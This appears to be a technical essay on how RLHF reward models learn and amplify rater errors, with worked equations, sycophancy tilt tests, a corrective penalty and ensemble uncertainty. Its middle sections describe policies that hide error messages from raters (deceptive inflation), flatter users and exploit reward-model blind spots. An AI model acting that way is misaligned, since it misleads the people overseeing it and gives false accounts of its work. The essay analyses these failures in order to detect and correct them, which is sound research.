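# Designing a training signal that exposes its own failures without overfitting to reviewers

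## How human ratings become a training signal, and what the loss leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its output. Developers use it for qualities they can recognise but cannot easily define, such as tact, clarity or a sensible amount of detail. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it within post-training, the training that follows once a model has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers gives the model the basic habit of answering questions. Preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. A newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on tasks where a program can check the result.

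The language model being trained is called the policy because the mathematics treats it as a distribution over responses to a prompt. RLHF raises the probability of responses that people approve of, but approval can differ from quality. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective". Whether that signal would show the gap growing depends on how ratings are converted into numbers.

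### From comparisons to a score

A rater is a person who scores or compares a model's outputs. Usually, the rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was longer and correct. The label doesn't record whether the rater chose it for its correctness, courtesy or length.

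Developers collect comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn the choices into a score they fit a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. In practice this is a language model with its output layer swapped for one that produces a number. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the score to the raters' choices:

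$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. A reward gap of zero corresponds to an even chance, a gap of 1 to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, a gap of 2 to 88%. Fitting the model means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

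$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an early system in which about 40 contractors supplied the judgements and the reward model's data covered some 33,000 prompts. Raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Because these comparisons were strongly correlated, the reward model overfitted in one pass when the researchers shuffled them all together, and they had to keep each prompt's comparisons together.

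The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention (the InstructGPT team set it so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero). This is harmless for ranking, but it means that a score doesn't show whether a response is good enough. When both responses are bad, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns that the chosen response is better but not that both are inadequate.

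### From the score to a policy

Developers then train the policy to produce responses with high scores. If they did only that, the policy could drift to responses that score well because of the reward model's mistakes, so they add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the KL-regularised objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

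The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The parameter $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the less the penalty counts. (Notation varies. The InstructGPT researchers put $\beta$ in front of the penalty, so a large value there means gentle training.)

If the policy could take any shape at all, the solution would have a simple form:

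$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

In this idealisation, training reweights the responses the starting model could already write. If one response's reward is higher than another's by $d$, training multiplies its odds against the other by $e^{\beta d}$. Real training algorithms only approximate this formula, but it is good enough to reason with.

A developer can also use the reward model without further training. In best-of-n, the developer draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Here n replaces $\beta$ in controlling how far the output moves from the starting policy. Unlike training against the reward model, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a tiny reward advantage counts as much as a huge one.

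### Three rewards that are easy to confuse

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The gold reward, which the paper calls the "oracle" reward, is the best available measure of what the developer wants, such as the verdict of experts with no time limit. The human reward is what raters report under working conditions. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of what raters would report, and training maximises only this one.

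In a pilot study for their programming experiment, they found that people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. They therefore built a proxy that accepted any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Its verdicts correlated with those of human raters at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans. Actual correctness, defined as passing every test in the benchmark, correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. The proxy imitated the raters nearly as well as another rater would, but it measured only whether a program passed two easy tests.

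Imitation error is the gap between the proxy reward and the human reward. It arises when there are too few comparisons, the reward model is too small, or the policy starts to write things unlike anything the raters saw. Collecting more comparisons reduces it, especially comparisons of the current policy's output. The InstructGPT recipe allows for repeated rounds of collection, though in practice most of its comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. A developer can measure imitation error directly, at least for responses like those already compared, by holding out some comparisons and checking the reward model's predictions against them.

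Rater error is the distance between human reward and gold reward. It arises when raters hurry, lack expertise, or favor answers that are long, assertive or flattering. Collecting more comparisons from the same people under the same conditions only estimates the mistake more precisely. More time, better tools, different raters or clearer instructions help. The InstructGPT project had two visible sources of such error. Its raters had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the users meant. The researchers also had raters put helpfulness first during training, but asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

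A developer who knows only that the finished model is poor cannot tell which of these errors caused the problem, and money spent fixing the wrong one is wasted.

### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an agreeable answer that confirms it with a true answer that corrects it. They prefer the false answer 60% of the time. (The resulting habit in a model has a name, sycophancy.) Let $d$ be the reward of the false answer minus the reward of the true one. The expected loss is

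$$L(d) = -0.6 \ln \sigma(d) - 0.4 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

The derivative of the loss is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, which is zero when the reward model gives the false answer a 60% chance of winning. That happens at $d = \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$, a margin in favour of the false answer, where the loss is 0.673 nats.

A reward model that favours the truth and gives the true answer the 60% chance has a loss of 0.754. That is worse than a coin toss, which has a loss of 0.693. A reward model that is 90% sure of the true answer has a loss of 1.42. On this pair, any reward model that ranks the true answer higher has a higher loss than the coin toss, and the loss rises with its confidence. A developer who picks the candidate with the lowest loss therefore rejects the truthful ones. A million more comparisons would not change this, because they would only estimate the figure of 0.405 more precisely.

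A low loss means that the reward model imitates the raters, including their errors. Shapira and colleagues describe a systematic bias of this kind as a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. They contrast it with verifiable rewards, where a preference for wrong answers would mean that the checker was badly specified. With human ratings, the reward model can learn such a preference even when it is fitted correctly.

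Training then turns the raters' three-to-two preference for the false answer into a stronger preference in the policy. Suppose the starting policy gives the false answer 20% of the time and the true one 80%. In the idealised formula, the gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of the false answer by $1.5^{\beta}$, which raises its share to 65% at $\beta = 5$ and 94% at $\beta = 10$. Best-of-n also amplifies the preference, because it selects the false answer whenever that answer appears among the n samples. With n = 16, this happens 97% of the time.

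The result gets stranger as more raters make the same error. The table gives the best-fitting gap and the lowest attainable loss for one such pair, along with the chance that two randomly drawn raters agree.

| Raters who prefer the false answer | Best-fitting gap in its favour | Lowest attainable loss (nats) | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.673 | 52% |
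| 75% | 1.10 | 0.562 | 63% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 82% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.056 | 98% |

As an error spreads among raters, the loss falls and agreement rises, so both of the figures a developer would normally watch improve. The loss falls because unanimous raters are easy to predict. The InstructGPT paper reported that its training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time and that a separate group did so 77.3% of the time, and it called these rates quite high. They are respectable figures for consistency, but a panel with a shared blind spot would do at least as well.

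### When raters see only part of the work

More time might help a rushed rater, but it doesn't help when the rater can't see the relevant evidence. The standard example, which *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) revisits, is a simulated robot hand from 2017. People who watched it on video believed it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they rated it highly. Raters have the same problem with a language model that runs commands or reads web pages for a user, because they don't look at much of the work.

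Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such raters. In their model a rater sees an observation $o$, forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what actually happened, $s$, and prefers whichever option has the higher expected value under that belief. The developer fits a reward to these choices as if the rater had seen everything. Where the observation is a fixed function $o(s)$ of what happened, the fitted value of an episode comes out as

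$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

where $G$ is the true value. Each episode earns the value of what the rater thinks took place.

Their running example is small enough to do by hand. An agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a further software package. The rater reads only the log. Drivers alone are worth 1, a working CUDA adds 10, a failed attempt costs 5, and hiding the failure by suppressing error messages costs an extra $r$. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. Perhaps the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or perhaps it tried, failed and hid the error, which is worth $-4 - r$. If the rater gives concealment a probability $p_{\text{hide}}$, that log looks worth $1 - p_{\text{hide}}(5 + r)$. A log with an open error message is worth $-4$. Concealment therefore looks better whenever

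$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the threshold is five sixths, so a rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a clean log hides a failure before the signal favours an honest log.

Suppose the installation has an even chance of working, and the rater thinks the policy is as likely as not to hide errors. An attempt that leaves errors visible is worth 3.5 on average. An attempt that suppresses them is worth only 3.0, but the rater estimates its value at 4.5, so the policy learns to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the policy appears better by making the rater overestimate its value. The definition does not require intent.

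Making the rater more suspicious does not solve the problem. Suppose the installation has a 10% chance of success, so the policy should stop after the drivers, but the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides something. Stopping is worth 1 but looks like $-4.4$ to the rater. The policy therefore attempts the installation in the open, at a true average of $-2.5$, because a visible failure looks less bad than a short log, even one that hides nothing. This loss of true value for the sake of looking better to the rater is called overjustification.

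Lang and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if RLHF favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the average overestimate must grow or the average underestimate must shrink. The result also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still lacks the information the rater missed.

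A developer may not be able to correct for the blind spot, even knowing exactly what raters believe about the parts they can't see. When raters see everything and choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every episode up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. When raters see only part of an episode, the comparisons determine only averages of the true values, weighted by the raters' beliefs $B$. Any change to the true values that leaves all of these averages the same is undetectable. Some of these changes can be ruled out because an episode's value must be the sum of the rewards for its steps. Lang and colleagues call the remaining changes the ambiguity.

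In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the raters' choices determine only a weighted average of the rewards for the two cases. A reward function that gives a high reward for success with errors suppressed, and a lower one for success without suppression to compensate, fits every comparison perfectly and still trains the agent to hide errors. A companion example about a different package has no such ambiguity, and a correct model of the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the true rewards. The researchers tested both examples with a synthetic rater, in four settings. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, but the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained in that setting too.

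Probably no one could write down $B$ for real people, because beliefs differ from one rater to the next and nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues do show, however, that where the ambiguity vanishes, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Raters' beliefs also extend beyond what has already happened. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people with different ideas of what an agent can do changed which behaviour they preferred. *RLHS* (2025) raises a similar concern about prediction, since a rater who must guess at the consequences of an answer is also judging something they cannot see.

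### What would make a shared error visible

If two panels of raters return identical comparisons, the loss, fitted rewards, agreement rate and final policy will be the same, even if one panel favours true answers and the other false ones. No statistic computed from the comparisons alone can distinguish the two cases. Telling them apart requires a measurement that would come out differently if the raters were wrong.

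The developer can establish the truth independently for a sample of outputs, using experts with no time limit or questions whose answers are already known, and compare the raters' choices with it. The developer can also give some raters the full record while the rest see the usual extract. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a small number of these full-record judgements with many based on the extract. They also suggest letting raters question the policy about what it did, which would bring in knowledge that no rater has. But the answers are themselves outputs of the policy, so they don't help a rater who cannot check them.

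These added measurements cost more than another batch of comparisons, so a developer can afford them for only a fraction of the outputs. The design problem is to decide which outputs to measure and to determine whether the measurements stay informative once the policy trains against them.

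## Testing raters and the reward model for bias before training

Questions that contain a false belief are an easy way to check for rater error, because the developer already knows the right answer. They also test for sycophancy, whether the user states the false belief or only implies it. The developer can run this test before any training, so the policy has not yet been able to learn to exploit the raters' errors.

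### Measuring the tilt

The developer starts with questions that have settled answers and adds a user's mistaken belief to each one. Shapira and colleagues took their questions from SycophancyEval, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) released with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges the model's last answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

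Each prompt then needs two groups of responses, one endorsing the false belief and one correcting it. A language model can write both. Shapira and colleagues gave a model the same prompt under two sets of instructions, one telling it to support the user's stance and the other telling it to put accuracy first. If the user guesses that unused muscle turns into fat, the first group confirms it and the second explains why it can't happen. The reward model scores every response, and the difference between the two averages is the reward tilt:

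$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ agrees}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) \mid y \text{ corrects}\big]$$

A positive tilt means the false answers score higher on average. The arbitrary zero point of the scores cancels out because both groups of answers are to the same prompt.

Ideally the two groups would differ only in whether they agree, which is difficult to arrange. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. An older model also rewarded long answers, while several newer ones penalised them. Comparing a short, unhedged agreement with a long, hedged correction could therefore show a preference unrelated to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for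 length or sentiment.

Matching the groups on length and hedging helps, as would adding a control prompt in which someone other than the user holds the false belief. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring sycophancy in language models, uses this contrast to separate the effect of including an opinion in the prompt from the effect of attributing it to the user. If a reward model's bias is just as large when a third party holds the belief, agreement with the user is probably not the cause.

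The developer should also show the pairs to raters. If the raters choose the corrections but the reward model scores the agreeing answers higher, the fault is imitation error. If the raters also choose the agreeing answers, the fault is rater error, which more comparisons from the same people would not fix.

With 64 responses in each group, the standard error of the tilt is about 0.18 of the standard deviation of scores within a group, so a tilt below roughly a third of a standard deviation could easily be noise.

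### From tilt to behaviour

Let $g$ equal 1 for a response that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In the idealised formula, training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales. Shapira and colleagues show that the rate of agreement then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

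Training amplifies agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than correcting ones. The same equation holds if $g$ instead marks flattery or any other behaviour that someone can score.

For a yes-or-no behaviour the equation simplifies. Write $p$ for the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing and correcting responses:

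$$\text{change in rate} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is the same as multiplying the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters preferred the false answer and the gap was 0.405, this factor is $1.5^5 = 7.6$ at $\beta = 5$, which raised the rate of the false answer from 20% to about 65%. If the starting policy gave the false answer only 1% of the time, the same reward would raise that rate to just 7%. A policy that rarely gives the false answer leaves little for training to amplify, so the developer should record the starting rate next to the tilt.

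Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change is approximately $\beta\, p(1-p)\, \Delta$ and its direction depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. This mean-gap condition is the reason for measuring a difference between averages.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. Choosing the best of $n$ draws changes the rate of agreement by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(g, U^{n-1})$, so agreement increases if agreeing responses are concentrated at the top of the ranking. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) instead use game theory in *Epistemic Traps*, and conclude that sycophancy can be a stable outcome when the learner cannot tell approval from accuracy.

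### Why counting votes misleads

To trace a tilt back to the raters, one has to look at mixed pairs, where one response agrees and the other corrects. Comparisons between two agreeing responses, or two corrections, cannot create a gap between the groups. For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing response. The bias statistic is the average log-odds:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

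with $y_1$ drawn from the agreeing responses and $y_0$ from the corrections. If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the reward model has unlimited comparisons and capacity, then $B(x)$ equals the tilt exactly.

A simple count of the pairs that favour agreement can get the direction of the bias wrong. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because one agreeing response in ten is absurd. The log-odds are 0.20 for the nine and −3.89 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.21. Agreement wins in 90% of the pairs, yet the learned reward favours correction on average. Pooling all the votes can also get the direction wrong. With nine pairs at 60% and one at 1%, agreement gets 54% of the votes, but the average log-odds is −0.09.

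The average can also mislead as optimization pressure grows. Shapira and colleagues give a small counterexample in which rare, extreme rewards reverse the direction of the effect as $\beta$ increases. The 55% example behaves similarly. Suppose all corrections score the same and the starting policy agrees 20% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the agreement rate falls slightly, as the negative tilt predicts. But as $\beta$ increases, training soon removes the absurd responses, so they no longer pull down the average reward for agreement. The agreement rate exceeds 20% once $\beta$ passes about 0.4, and it reaches 38% at $\beta = 5$ and 63% at $\beta = 10$. Best-of-16 raises it to 96%, because the ordinary agreeing responses outrank every correction.

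A developer who expects to optimize strongly against the reward model should therefore compare $m_1$ and $m_0$ at the planned $\beta$, as well as the plain averages. This comparison requires enough samples to measure the top of each group's score distribution.

Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the tilt is at least $B(x) - \varepsilon / \big(\delta(1-\delta)\big)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an average error of two percentage points lowers this bound by 0.22, so a bias of 0.405 would still guarantee a positive tilt. With an error of five points, it would not. The researchers also construct a case with four responses where raters' average log-odds on mixed pairs is +0.32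 but the best-fitting reward has a tilt of −0.07, so the reward model has to be measured as well as the raters.

### Tilt in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues ran the test on three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Each reward model scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt. The tilt was positive on a similar share of prompts for all three, roughly 30–40%. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the language model's first answer than when the user suggested an answer.

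The reward therefore favoured the truth on most prompts. The 30–40% figure counts prompts without measuring the size of each tilt, so it doesn't determine whether agreement would rise or fall overall. Part of that share may also be harmless, because agreement isn't an error on some of the prompts. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer.

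The second experiment tested whether tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-$n$ to a separate policy, using the same reward model. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the others. On the full set of prompts, the policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

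Some of this agreement is expected, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The experiment still matters for testing before training, when the developer measures bias on responses written for the test rather than by the policy. Here, that bias predicted the direction in which the policy's own responses changed. These reward models were small, but Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy persists in reward models at or near the state of the art.

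### What raters reward

The evidence on whether the bias comes from people has become more mixed over time. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, for 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs raised that probability and was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised it.

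They then gathered 266 misconceptions, about half from an existing benchmark and a podcast and the rest generated with GPT-4, and compared answers to each. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096. The type of correction also matters when a developer builds the matched groups, because bare corrections will exaggerate the tilt toward sycophantic answers.

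Five human raters per pair compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. For example, the model repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem less often under best-of-n sampling but more often as reinforcement learning progressed. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

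The largest recent check, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. It used a language model to grade responses from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes from people using an open website) and Community Alignment (judgements from annotators in five countries). The table shows how much more often the preferred response was the more validating one, and how much more often it agreed when it should not have.

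| Dataset | More validating | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +2.3 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +0.1 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these figures weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, because much of the preference for validation came from cases where the user was right. On valid factual claims, for example, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

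The figures in the last column are small partly because the grader gave both responses the same verdict in about 85% of the HH-RLHF pairs. Those pairs can't show whether raters favoured inappropriate agreement. Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected response did so in 6.4%. When the verdicts differed, raters therefore preferred the inappropriately agreeing response 58% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the worked example, where strong optimisation turned the preference into a large effect. The corresponding share is 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. These shares are only a rough guide to what a reward model would learn, because they pool many prompts and the responses differ in other ways.

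The grader adds some uncertainty. It matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items, but when two other language models judged whether a response's agreement was inappropriate, they matched the grader on only 71% and 78% of responses. All three models rated preferred responses as more validating in every dataset. The direction of that result therefore looks solid, but the exact sizes are less certain.

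A dataset can also bias a reward model when its raters judge correctly. If most users make valid claims, raters will rightly reward agreement, and the model may learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing the data by the validity and topic of the claims, then reweighting it where needed. They did not train models on reweighted data, so the benefit is untested. The averages hide large differences that such an audit would reveal. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the validation gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

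Who does the rating may help explain such differences. A rater may pick an agreeable answer because it seems kind, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) provides some indirect support, citing research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

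The dataset figures don't show whether writing the prompt affects a rater's preference for validation. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, yet its overall validation gap is smaller than that of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers were asked to choose as if the requests were theirs. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. A better test would give the same pairs of answers to people who wrote the prompts and people who didn't. This matters for user feedback, such as the thumbs-up ratings behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, because the rater always wrote the prompt.

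A language model that replaces people as judge also needs to be tested for bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They then trained a small model against rubrics for 20 values, and against opposite rubrics for comparison. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the values emphasised and 36.9% with them suppressed. They had chosen these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, whereas 20 values picked at random gave effects in both directions. A developer can measure this kind of judge's bias the same way as a reward model's.

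### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the test finds a tilt and better raters are not available, the developer can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda(x)\, g(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

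This is the smallest penalty that stops training from raising the rate of agreement. It produces the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those that meet that condition. Responses within each group keep their relative probabilities, so the penalty preserves the rest of what the reward model learned about them.

In the 60% example, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the raters' bias and keeps the false answer at its starting rate of 20%. The penalty doesn't reduce that rate because it is meant only to prevent an increase. In the example with nine pairs at 55%, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 0.1$, but a penalty of 0.18 is needed at $\beta = 5$. A developer who raises the pressure therefore needs to recompute the penalty.

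Finding a separate $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. The practical version uses one value for all prompts with a false belief. This holds the average rate of agreement steady, though agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the proposal end to end, so it is unknown how much of RLHF's benefit would survive in a real training run. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

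The other limit is that the penalty depends on a detector, which has to decide whether each response during training endorses the user's belief. It must also be clear that the belief is false, because a penalty on all agreement would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. Establishing that a belief is false is easy on test questions but hard on ordinary prompts. Endorsement can also be implicit, as when a response mentions only the evidence on the user's side. Training would then reward the policy for endorsing false beliefs in ways the detector misses.

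A simple detector may not be enough. Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from a reward model by finding a single direction in its internal activations that corresponded to each bias and deleting it. This worked for length, hedging and answer position, but not for sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues tried a cruder remedy that needs no detector. They added a user's request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that the reward model scored. Best-of-n sampling gave less sycophantic responses with this change than without it, but did much worse than with an ideal reward model that always favoured the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, with a policy instructed to be sycophantic, the highest-scoring of 4,096 responses was sycophantic about 75% of the time under the original reward model and about 25% under the ideal one.

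A developer who trains against a detector can no longer rely on it to measure success. If the detector's agreement rate falls, the policy may have become more honest or just harder to catch. Human readers, or a second detector that isn't used in the reward, can help tell which happened.

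## Making a reward model show where it is unreliable

The tests in the previous section can only find biases that the developer already suspects. During training, the policy will produce responses that nobody thought to test. An ordinary reward model gives each of them a single score, which doesn't show whether the model was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

An ensemble gives a rough measure of where a reward model is unreliable. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons and changes only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. The models end up with similar scores for a response when the comparisons are enough to determine how good it is. Otherwise, each model's score depends on its seed, so the scores tend to differ.

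### Turning five scores into one

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| B | 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.8, 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 1.68 |

B ranks higher by the mean, and A ranks higher by the minimum. A third rule subtracts a multiple $k$ of the standard deviation from the mean. It ranks A higher once $k$ passes about 0.25, and at $k = 1$ the scores are 1.94 for A and 0.72 for B. B's lead is larger under the median, often recommended as a robust choice, than under the mean, because three of the five models rate B highly. The medians are 3.5 for B and 2.0 for A.

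Despite the scatter, B may be an excellent answer of a kind the raters never saw, and the cautious rules would then reject it.

These rules also require the models to share a zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary. If the first model's scores for this prompt were all 10 points lower, B's mean would still be 0.4 higher than A's. But the first model would now supply the minimum for both responses, −8 for A and −6 for B, so B would now have the higher minimum as well. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero.

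How much caution is right depends on the optimisation pressure. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual rules from one formula. For $J$ reward models, and with $\beta$ as the optimisation pressure, it is

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-\beta r_j(x,y)}\right)$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the mean, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the minimum. Between these extremes, it is roughly the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Response B scores 2.26 at $\beta = 0.1$, 1.21 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.48 at $\beta = 5$, while A stays close to 2.0 throughout. A developer who plans to optimise harder should therefore discount disagreement more heavily.

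### When all five are wrong together

A third response, C, is a long answer that deserves a score of 1.0. All five reward models have learned to favour length, and each gives it 3.0. The mean and minimum are therefore both 3.0, and the standard deviation is zero. C ranks above A and B by the mean, the minimum and, for any value of $k$, the penalised mean. The developer cannot tell from the scores that C is overrated.

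Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what an ensemble can and cannot cancel. In the simplest case, each model's error is the sum of a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u_j$ of its own. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

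where disagreement is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Adding models shrinks the second part of the error but leaves the first alone, and the shared part doesn't appear in the disagreement at all. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores by themselves cannot reveal it. C's five scores of 3.0 would be the same if C really deserved 3.0.

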